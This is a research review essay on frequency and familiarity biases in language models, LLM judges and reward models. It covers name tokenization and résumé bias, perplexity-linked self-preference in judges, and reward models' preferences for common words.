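The figures for all items are higher than they would be for a random sample because the researchers included only very common and very rare names, which are easy to tell apart. Within each group, the match was moderate at best.

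Pairwise choices matched the counts better than direct scores at both sizes. This could mean comparisons draw more heavily on familiarity, which would matter for pairwise judges. But the pairwise ranking also uses far more data. Each item was compared with 399 others, and averaging over so many choices removes much of the noise that remains in three direct scores.

The question was about popularity, so agreement with the counts is not in itself an error. How often a name comes up is good evidence of how popular it is, and a person would use it too. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow training exposure more closely than real-world popularity. Their correlations don't test this, because they compare page views and the models' judgements with exposure, but not with each other.

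The study shows that a model's popularity judgments follow the counts in its own training text. It does not show whether the same information affects answers about the length of rivers, but researchers could now test this. Lehmann and colleagues' experiment included earlier OLMo models, so a repeat with the newer ones could use exact counts instead of page views.

### Which personal names get a single token?

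Frequency also affects how a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, handles a name. It usually gives common strings their own token and breaks rarer ones into pieces. "Emily" may be a single token while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee".

This complicates research on discrimination, which often uses first names to signal race or gender. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) found that White and male names were the most likely to be single tokens in BERT, an early language model. The researchers put 686 names into questions about everyday social situations and recorded which wrong answers the model chose for each name. The pattern of errors differed between racial groups when the number of tokens was the same, and between short and long tokenizations when race and gender were the same. The study didn't control for name frequency separately, so some of the effect of token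 length could be due to how common the names were.

Newer tokenizers have much larger vocabularies, but the imbalance remains. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 current tokenizers in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* Only 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 49.8% of male names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of female names. The figure was 47.2% for names associated with White voters, 46.4% for those associated with Asian and Pacific Islander voters, and 17.6% for those associated with Black voters.

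Differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the names' frequency and length. The odds that a name associated with Black voters was a single token were 0.42 times those for a White-associated name. If the White-associated name had a 50% chance, the other would have about 30%. The odds for male names were 3.36 times those for female names. But the researchers measured frequency among Florida voters, whereas tokenizers are built from text. If books and news mention men more often than women, male names will be more common in text than the voter register suggests, and the adjustment won't remove that difference.

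Nayeem and Rafiei also looked for effects inside three small models. They paired names of similar frequency, length and demographic associations, where one name was a single token and the other was split into two or three, and placed them in prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending. At an intermediate layer, they measured how likely the model was to use adjectives such as "excellent" or "lacking". The single-token name raised the probability of adjectives expressing promise, competence or trustworthiness by 2 to 3 percentage points. In medical prompts, it also raised the probability of adjectives expressing concern, such as "worried", so the effect was not a general preference for positive words.

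Most of this came from Qwen3-4B, where the gaps ranged from 0.154 to 0.366 on a scale that weights each adjective by its strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, they ranged only from 0.002 to 0.026. At the models' output, the average effect for hiring and medical assessment had reversed. A name's tokenization therefore seems to affect how some models process it, but these results don't show that applicants with single-token names get better verdicts. The researchers say they have not isolated tokenization as a cause, because they could not observe how often each name appeared in training.

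### Do résumé studies control for name frequency?

Résumé studies change the name on an otherwise identical application and check whether the verdict changes. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. Over about 30,700 decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They chose the first candidate listed 63.5% of the time. This effect was larger, but swapping the names prevented it from favouring either gender.

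Name frequency is an unlikely explanation for the preference for women. Rozado took the names from ChatGPT-generated lists of popular names and describes no attempt to match men's and women's names for frequency. But if male names are more familiar to models, as the tokenizer counts suggest, familiarity should have helped the men. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender increased the share of women chosen to 58.9%, so the models were probably responding to gender itself.

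The effect was much weaker when the models rated one CV at a time, with women's average scores only 0.09 standard deviations higher. The CVs were closely matched, so a small preference was enough to decide the forced choices. Reasoning models were no less biased than the others. Reasoning could help a model compare rivers by recalling a fact that settled the question, but two equally good CVs contain no such fact.

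Other studies choose names mainly for the group they signal:

- *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) draws names at random from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names that economists had used in field experiments with employers.
- *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names from eight groups defined by race and gender, with common surnames that have strong racial associations. This avoids rare surnames but doesn't make the groups' first names equally familiar.
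- *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) uses 400 first names. One model, Nemotron, gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The second group is probably the rarer one in English text, so a preference for familiar names would predict the opposite.

Like the tests of author labels, these designs can't separate the effect of a name's associations from the effect of its frequency, though the pattern of results sometimes does. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet recommended lower pay for her. A general preference for familiar names should favour the same candidate in both decisions.

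*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is the clearest attempt to control for name frequency. It tested three embedding models, which convert documents into lists of numbers. The models ranked over 500 real résumés by their similarity to job descriptions, so they were search tools rather than judges that write a verdict. To measure frequency, the researchers counted each name in Dolma, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens.

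In the first test, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black names, roughly the ratio of the two groups in the US population. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of comparisons and Black names in 8.6%. In the second test, the researchers replaced the White names with rarer ones that matched the Black names in frequency. The models then favoured Black names in 51.9% of comparisons and White names in 22.2%.

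The reversal shows how much the choice of names matters. Frequency is an obvious explanation, but the two tests don't isolate it because the names also differed in other ways. The first set of White men's names included John and Joe, while the second included Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older applicant. Rebeca, one of the White women's names in the second set, may read as Hispanic. Even a preference based entirely on frequency would disadvantage real applicants from groups whose names are rarer in text.

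### When is familiarity a reasonable cue?

In Lehmann and colleagues' pairs, before balancing, the more popular item was the larger one in 68% of comparisons of countries, 65% of stadiums and 63% of cities. With no other information about two cities, a model should choose the more popular one. For buildings, the figure was 50%, so popularity didn't help. For chemical elements, it was 24%, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the best known, and a model would do better to choose the less popular one.

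The harm from a popularity bias therefore depends on the question. Take the model that is right 60% of the time when popularity points to the correct answer and 50% when it doesn't, which gives it 55% accuracy on the balanced set. If the same two rates held for other pairs, it would score 56.3% on cities (0.63 × 60 + 0.37 × 50) and 52.4% on elements. Popularity pointed to the correct answer more than half the time for eight of the ten attributes, so the bias would usually help a little, although it looks like pure error on the balanced set.

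Familiarity is also worth less when better evidence is available. Being the more famous of two cities is worth about 0.5 in log-odds, which can decide between two vague guesses but should not outweigh population figures that the model has good reason to trust. A résumé already lists the candidate's qualifications, and these stay in place when researchers swap the names on two applications. A model that changes its verdict to favour the same name is therefore making an error.

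## Do judges overrate text they find easy to predict?

A whole answer, like a name, can be familiar to a judge. Familiar text has low perplexity, meaning that the judge can predict it easily. The hypothesis is that judges score such text higher than people do. The comparison with people is needed because clear, relevant answers tend to be predictable, so a judge may be right to score them highly.

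### Likelihood bias

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, built the human comparison into their measure. They define likelihood bias as a tendency to overrate likely text and underrate unlikely text, relative to human ratings, and they calculate it in three steps:

1. For each text, compute the log of its probability given the task and the input.
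2. Subtract the human score from the judge's score, after rescaling the two sets of scores to the same mean and range.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the results of steps 1 and 2 across all the texts.

Suppose people give a likely sentence and an unlikely one 4 points each, while a judge gives them 5 and 3. The judge has overrated the likely sentence by 1 point and underrated the unlikely one by 1 point. If people had also given 5 and 3, the judge's scores would not count as bias.

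The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B on two tasks. In data-to-text, a system turns database entries into English sentences, and people had rated these sentences on five criteria. In grammatical error correction, people had rated corrected sentences for grammar and fluency. The table shows the bias before and after the paper's proposed remedy.

| Task and criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B |
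|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text, all criteria | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.02 |
| Data-to-text, relevance | 0.43 → 0.31 | 0.28 → 0.15 |
| Data-to-text, fluency | 0.26 → 0.29 | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| Error correction, all criteria | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.21 → 0.18 |

Both judges showed the bias on every criterion. It was stronger for relevance than for fluency, which makes sense because likelihood is a fair clue to fluency but a weaker clue to whether a sentence covers the right facts.

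The remedy replaces eight random worked examples in the judge's prompt with the eight in which the judge had most clearly overrated a likely text or underrated an unlikely one, each with its human score. On data-to-text, this raised the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and human scores from 0.48 to 0.58 but left most of GPT-3.5's bias in place. On error correction, few of the changes were statistically significant.

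The measure has some weaknesses. OpenAI did not reveal GPT-3.5's likelihoods, so the researchers used Llama's for both judges. GPT-3.5's errors tracked Llama's likelihoods more closely than Llama's own errors did, which suggests a preference for generally predictable text more than for text familiar to a particular judge. Rescaling the judges' and people's scores to the same range also doesn't guarantee the same spread. If a judge uses extreme scores more often than people do, it will overrate good texts and underrate bad ones, and this will look like likelihood bias whenever the good texts are also the likelier ones.

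### The perplexity account of self-preference

A model usually finds its own writing easy to predict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers because they favour predictable text, whoever wrote it.

The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. When people had preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people had preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point gap was the largest among eight judges. The gap probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Some of the remaining votes must have been close calls or mistakes, and a fair judge would disagree with those too.

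To test their explanation, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. Four of the six judges they could test responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. Further tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave the same result. When the researchers compared answers of similar perplexity, four of the original six judges treated their own answers much like those of other models.

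This supports the idea that judges overrate predictable text, but it is weaker evidence that predictability explains self-preference. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but its perplexities were not available. All six judges tested found their own answers more predictable on average, yet three of them rated those answers slightly lower than people did. One of the three, a model from the OpenAssistant project, was also among the four that overreacted to perplexity. If favoring predictable text were the main cause of self-preference, this judge should have overrated its own answers.

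A judge's preferences may also depend on style or policy. In one example, when a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while people preferred an answer that just gave the list. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies.

Other experiments are consistent with the perplexity account but don't prove it. Chae and colleagues found no reliable shared self-preference among blind judges when every model had to pick from the same pre-written sentences, so that no model's wording could be more familiar than another's. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model to rewrite all the answers in an "attractive" style. It measured self-preference as the percentage of pairs in which a judge chose its own answer, minus the percentage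 in which a panel of strong models chose that answer. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 after the rewriting. The rewriting made the wording less distinctive, but it also removed clues to authorship, and either change could have caused the fall.

### People like predictable text too

For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. Readers gave slightly lower ratings to stories with higher perplexity. The correlation was −0.23 for effectiveness, −0.21 for elaboration, and weaker for most other qualities. An LLM judge's scores also fell as perplexity rose, on all 11 qualities. The judge's correlations were moderate even for novelty and originality, where one might expect unpredictable writing to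 do well.

The judge was not told who had written each story, but it favoured the AI stories. It gave them an average of 4.97 out of 5 for authenticity, compared with 4.42 for the human stories. Readers gave the AI stories an average of 3.50 and the human stories 3.27. For creativity, the judge gave every AI story a 5, while the readers' scores for the two groups did not differ significantly.

So the judge probably gave predictable writing more credit than the readers did, though the experiment doesn't isolate predictability, since AI stories may also have tidier or more conventional plots. The judge gave every AI story a 5 on six of the qualities, so perplexity could not have affected how it ranked those stories against each other on those six.

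Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. If people overrate familiar phrasing, a judge that agrees with them perfectly will share the error, and a test for likelihood bias based on their ratings won't detect it. Questions with known answers avoid this problem.

### Is a preference for English a preference for predictable text?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether perplexity explains judges' preference for English, using 11,478 exam questions in 15 languages. In the relevant test, a judge chose between an answer in English and one in another language, only one of which was correct. They instructed the judge to ignore language. They measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct minus its accuracy when the other answer was correct.

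For M-Prometheus-14B, the judge described in most detail, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so the difference accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. At the same perplexity difference, the judge still favored an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to a regression that already included perplexity improved the predictions most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

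The perplexity figures are quite noisy, which could make language look more important than it is. The researchers wanted to measure how predictable an answer's content was, not its phrasing, so they had GPT-4.1 insert each answer into a sentence in the judge's own style. The results could be awkward, as in the published example "the action is apart from its effects, morally permissible, regardless of its consequences". This noise weakens the correlation with perplexity, so more of the variation can be attributed to language.

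The correlation could also overstate the bias. A judge that can answer a question correctly will assign the right answer a higher probability and also choose it, so some of the link between perplexity and preference comes from accuracy rather than bias.

### Self-preference at similar perplexity

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges to decide whether an answer met specific criteria. They looked only at criteria that the answer had failed and calculated a ratio:

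ratio = (share of its own failures a judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where the criteria are software tests. It wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests its own code had failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' code, a ratio of 20.

For nine open models, the researchers calculated each judge's perplexity for every answer and sorted the answers into quarters by perplexity. They also asked each judge whether it had written the answer. The table shows the ratio for the most predictable quarter and for a judge's own answers, split by whether it recognised them. The last column compares each judge's shortest and longest answers and also includes three commercial models. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and IFEval tests whether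 a model follows instructions such as "no commas".

| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Recognised as its own | Not recognised | Shortest / longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 | 0.90 / 5.32 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.96 / 1.10 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.07 / 1.02 |

Among predictable answers, self-preference clearly remained on LiveCodeBench, barely remained on HealthBench and disappeared on IFEval. The ratios for the less predictable quarters of answers are too uncertain to use, because those quarters contain few of a judge's own answers.

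Matching answers by quarter is also coarse. If a judge's own answers cluster at the most predictable end of the lowest quarter, they are still more familiar than the answers they are compared with. Without any matching, the nine judges' ratios average about 1.8 on LiveCodeBench, 1.0 on HealthBench and 1.1 on IFEval. The researchers may have pooled the judges differently, but these averages suggest that matching removed some of the self-preference on two of the three benchmarks.

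Recognition separates the ratios well on LiveCodeBench, but it isn't independent of predictability. Text isn't marked with its author, so a judge can reasonably label text as its own when it finds the text easy to predict. It may also label code as its own because the code looks good, and then pass it for the same reason.

### How much family preference goes with predictability?

The strongest recent evidence for a link comes from *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) answered 194 prompts, and judges from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. No judge scored its own answers, but each scored some from its own family. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 points more than the other judges did.

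Answers from a judge's own model family were much easier for it to predict than other answers. Their average token probability (a geometric mean) was about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other answers. These correspond to perplexities of 2 and 4.

In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, coming from the same model family as the judge added 0.299 to an answer's log-odds of winning. Adding the difference in predictability as a control cut this to 0.116. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, the same-family answer's estimated chance of winning falls from 57% to 53%.

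The researchers caution against reading the 61% reduction as the share of family preference that predictability causes. Models in one family may share both phrasing and criteria for a good answer, in which case predictability would correlate with the judge's preference without causing it. The researchers also measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

Two annotators agreed on a verdict for 248 pairs, which allows the judges to be compared with people. Controlling for that verdict left the family effect about the same (0.370 before and 0.382 after), so quality, as far as the annotators could see it, doesn't explain why judges favour models from their own family. But the regression with predictability did not include the human verdicts, so it can't show that judges give predictable text more credit than people do.

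### Does training give judges a taste for predictable text?

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, tends to make a model's writing more uniform, and it might also teach the model to reward uniform writing by others. Chen and colleagues found no general increase in self-preference after post-training, and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 25.6 points to 0.2. However, their measure can make an incompetent judge look biased. If the panel chooses a weak model's answers only 10% of the time, and that model judges by guessing, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a self-preference of 40 points.

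Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, dealt with this by testing each judge's competence first. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. In both families, the base model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. OLMo-2 then goes through a final stage of reinforcement learning. Each of the seven versions, including the base models, wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

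In the competence check, each judge chose between a story and the same words in random order. A judge passed if it chose the story at least 80% of the time.

The researchers measured predictability with a surprise score, the average of −log(probability) over a story's tokens, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. They then fitted this regression for each judge:

p = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

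p is the judge's probability of choosing story x over story y, averaged over both orders. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable of two stories of equal length. For each version, the table shows how much less surprising its stories were than the base model's, as measured by the other family's base model, how often it rejected the scrambled story, and its b when asked which story was "better".

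| Version | Surprise of its stories | Chose real story, "better" | Chose real story, "more creative" | b, "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | baseline | 100% | 95% | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | 97% | 47% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | 98% | 47% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | 98% | 48% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | baseline | 97% | 88% | +0.024 |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | 88% | 13% | +0.023 |
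| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | 98% | 40% | +0.076 |

Training made the stories more predictable, especially Zephyr's, but it barely changed the judges' preferences. The stories in the average pair judged by OLMo-2 differed by 0.40 in surprise. At that difference, the base model's slope of −0.057 gives the more predictable story an advantage of 2.3 percentage points, and the final version's slope gives it 2.8 points. Zephyr's judges favoured the less predictable story slightly, if at all.

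With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a modest change. The researchers put a one-sided 95% upper limit on how far training had moved any judge towards predictable stories: 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs with the widest differences.

Every trained judge failed the competence check when asked which text was "more creative". Zephyr's SFT version favored the less predictable text, choosing the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

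The limit of 5 points applies only to what training added. A base model might already overrate predictable writing. OLMo-2's base model did prefer it, but the study had no human ratings of these stories to show whether that preference was justified. No judge read its own family's stories, so the study did not test self-preference. Every pair compared stories from different training stages. When the researchers controlled for the stage, the slopes for OLMo-2's DPO and final versions changed from negative to slightly positive, so even the direction of the preference is uncertain.

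### Why good prose is often predictable

To separate predictability from training stage, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of stories from a single version of Zephyr that were equally good but not equally predictable, but they could not. Asking the model for an improbable story produced melodrama that was no harder to predict. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, produced less predictable stories but damaged some of them. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Picking the least predictable of the ordinary stories also turned up some that made no sense.

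The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that did the same would have made a defensible choice. The sample is tiny, but the difficulty is general, because text that follows from what came before is easier to predict and readers also value its coherence. Surprising mistakes don't fully explain the link, since only one of the seven sentences that broke the stories' logic was among the most surprising quarter of sentences in its story.

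*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) likewise notes that, in bias estimates generally, what looks like a judge's bias towards a feature is the part of apparent quality that correlates with that feature.

Short texts tend to have higher average surprise because the first tokens of a text are hard to predict when the model has little context. Suppose each of the first ten tokens has a surprise of 5 and each later one has a surprise of 2. A text of 20 tokens then averages 3.5 and a text of 200 tokens averages 2.15, although both are equally predictable after the opening. A judge that gives long answers higher scores will therefore seem to favor low perplexity. Nik Khah and Bahreini reduced this problem by putting the prompt before the story when they measured surprise. In an earlier version without the prompt, a one-word "story", "Silence", had scored 6.2.

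Ohi and colleagues' measure has the opposite problem because it uses the probability of the whole text. In the same example, the total surprise is 70 for the short text and 430 for the long one, so the long text counts as far less likely. Some of the likelihood bias they found could be a preference for short outputs.

### Which form of the hypothesis survives?

Some judges rate predictable text higher than people do, and this probably contributes to their preference for text from their own model family. The direct evidence comparing judges with people comes mostly from older models, such as GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Llama 2. The newer studies either lack human ratings or don't combine them with a measure of predictability.

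The evidence indicates that self-preference is not due solely to a preference for low perplexity. Some judges assign low perplexity to their own answers but still underrate them, and the family effect in Awuni and colleagues' study shrank but did not disappear. Perplexity doesn't fully explain the preference for English either, though better measurements might reduce the unexplained part.

None of these studies counted how often the words or phrases had appeared in training, so they don't show that word frequency causes any of this. Experiments on reward models, which can score single words, come closer to testing frequency itself.

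Awuni and colleagues' design suggests a way to hold quality fixed. Four judges compared the same two answers, and each judge found them predictable to a different degree. If the judges that found an answer more predictable also supported it more, its quality could not be the reason, because it was the same for all four. The judges could still differ in taste, so a firmer test would vary familiarity directly. Researchers could train copies of one judge on unrelated text in different styles, then have every copy judge the same answers. If each copy shifted towards answers in the style it was trained on, familiarity would be the likely cause.

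## Do reward models score common words higher?

Full answers differ in content, length and style at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of familiarity. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by having a reward model score single words and comparing the scores with how common the words are.

### Scoring every token

In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested reward models with a method they call exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for each token in its vocabulary as a one-token reply. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. The resulting ranking covers every token, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Because all the replies are one token long, a preference for long or short answers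 can't affect the ranking.

The researchers tested ten open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Nine were among the top twenty on RewardBench at the time, and the tenth was the best with 2 billion parameters. The models' rankings of tokens differed a good deal, even between models from the same developer. One Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" highest. The lowest-ranked tokens were mainly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and fragments of code in the Llama-based one.

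Some rare words scored very high. The Gemma-based model gave "felicity" 4.47, "love" 4.34 and "sonder" 4.22. "Sonder" was coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Both models also scored "LOVE" above the much more common "love", by 0.22 in one and 0.97 in the other. The larger gap corresponds to a 72% chance of preferring the capitals. Capitals add emphasis, so the two spellings aren't quite equivalent, but frequency is clearly not the main influence on these scores. Any effect it has would be a tendency across many words.

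Reward training also seems to remove some of the base model's preference for common words. Christian and colleagues ranked tokens by the probability that Gemma language models gave them as replies. "The" and "A" were near the top of many lists, although neither is an answer. Among the more meaningful words, "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked high in the base models but not in the reward models.

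### What the word counts predict

To look for a general tendency, the researchers fitted a regression for each reward model and each of three questions, which asked for the "greatest", "best" and "worst" thing ever. They then added a measure of how positive or negative each word is:

score = a + b × log(word frequency) + c × sentiment

A positive b means common words score higher than rare ones of the same sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant positive b (p < 0.05).

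| Question asks for | Frequency alone | Frequency and sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| the "best" thing | 10 | 2 |
| the "greatest" thing | 8 | 5 |
| the "worst" thing | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues correctly note that the adjustment did not eliminate the effect, but it did remove much of the effect for the two positive questions. For "best", eight of the ten significant results disappeared. The claim that reward models overvalue common words therefore depends heavily on the question about the worst thing, where the adjustment slightly strengthened the effect.

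Controlling for sentiment can lower the estimated effect of word frequency for "best" and raise it for "worst", as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that making a word ten times as common adds 0.1 to its score, and that words ten times as common are also 0.2 points more positive on average. If each point of sentiment adds 1 to the score for "best", a regression without sentiment gives a frequency effect of 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3. If each point subtracts 0.25 from the score for "worst", the regression gives 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Including sentiment gives the correct effect of 0.1 for both.

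In the real data, the adjusted results still differ between questions, whereas a prior that simply favoured common words should have about the same effect on every question. Sentiment may not capture everything that makes a word a good answer. Common negative words such as "war" and "death" name graver things than rare ones such as "mildew", so they are better answers to a question about the worst thing ever. Another possibility is that the reward models are less able to identify good answers to the negative question, which would let a prior influence the scores more. The researchers' search for high-scoring phrases gives this some support, since the best answers it found for "worst" generally scored lower than those for "best".

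The counts are a rough guide. "Best" and "greatest" mean almost the same, and the models' scores for the two questions were highly correlated, yet the adjusted counts were 2 and 5. Some slopes were presumably close to the threshold. The counts also don't measure the size of the effect, and with a large number of words even a tiny slope can be significant. Still, if frequency had no relation to the scores, chance would give a significant positive slope in only about one model in forty, so even 2 out of 10 is more than expected. The ten models aren't independent tests, though, because they come from only two families of base model and three are from one developer, Skywork.

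The frequencies come from the British National Corpus, a collection of British speech and writing from the late twentieth century. Llama and Gemma did not learn their word frequencies from it, and web text has a different mix of topics. Random mismatches would tend to hide a real effect rather than create one. But the corpus can't show whether a reward model responds to how often a word appeared in its own base model's training data, and it has no count for a recent coinage like "sonder".

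### Where could a preference for common words come from?

Christian and colleagues compare their result to the "mere-exposure effect" in psychology, in which people come to like things more as they encounter them more often. They suggest that some of the base model's knowledge of frequency carries over into the reward model.

The comparison also suggests that the preference for common words could come from the preference labels. If people like familiar words, labellers may have chosen answers that contain them, and a reward model would learn the preference from those choices even if nothing carried over from pretraining. Human ratings of the same words would help to check this. The researchers collected human rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of them. The reward models' rankings had an average rank correlation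 of 0.55 with each other and 0.29 with the human rankings. But the frequency analysis didn't use the human rankings, so it is unknown whether people would show the same slope.

If the base model is the source, reward models built on different base models should differ in the same ways as those base models. The 2025 study found only weak evidence of this. On its own, sharing a base model explained 27% of the variation in how closely two reward models' rankings agreed. But it explained little more once the analysis included how close the two were on the RewardBench leaderboard. The two explanations are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the leaderboard's top five and all six Llama-based models were between 10th and 20th.

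### Agency and communion

In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested inheritance more directly, using words that psychologists had sorted by meaning. "Agency" words, such as "success", "skills" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while "communion" words, such as "love", "friends" and "family", concern relationships. The researchers scored these words with the same ten reward models under 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

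For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They also appeared at the top of the rankings, where they matter most for training. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based models.

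Word frequency is a poor explanation for this difference, because the difference reversed when the question changed. When the question was about the worst thing, Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did, and agency words lower. A model with a fixed preference for the word "freedom" should rank it relatively high as an answer to either question, so these models seem to differ in how positively they rate the ideas of freedom and love.

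Another result from the same study fits better with a fixed preference for certain words. Among words from a dictionary of moral language, Llama-based models ranked those about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked those about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. Each base model may assign a higher probability to some of these words in general, perhaps because they occurred more often in its training text. But Christian and colleagues did not compare the scores with word counts, and the training texts are not public.

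### The same pattern in the base models

The researchers next tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, two language models of the kind that such reward models are built from. They gave each model the same questions and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by their probability as the next token. The pattern matched the one in the reward models, including the reversal for negative questions. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it was there before any preference training.

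They also converted the difference between two language models into a reward score. In theory, training a language model against a reward multiplies the probability of each reply by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. It is therefore possible to work backwards. If P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that two models give to a reply y, the reward that would turn the first model into the second is

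implied reward(y) = constant + k × log [Q(y) / P(y)]

where k is a scaling factor. Used directly, this formula gives huge scores to junk. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other 10⁻⁶, the log ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score(y) = ½ [P(y) + Q(y)] × log [Q(y) / P(y)]

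The junk token now scores about 0.000003. A word whose probability falls from 0.6 in one model to 0.1 in the other scores −0.63, so the measure picks out differences that would show up in the models' writing.

With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. These comparisons used only the question about the greatest thing ever, but the result is more convincing than a search through a prepared word list because the measure was not set up to look for agency or communion.

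### How much preference data removes the difference?

Published reward models differ in their training data and methods as well as their base models. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings for both. They trained on either about 77,000 preference pairs collected by Skywork or 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback.

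On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved checkpoint, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. The models moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowering them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". The preference data evidently changed the inherited pattern, but more passes over the same data didn't close the rest of the gap.

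Models trained on more pairs had a smaller gap at the end of training, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. The choice of dataset made little difference. The 100,000 figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since it comes from a few training runs on two small base models. The runs also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model's preferences with the same data.

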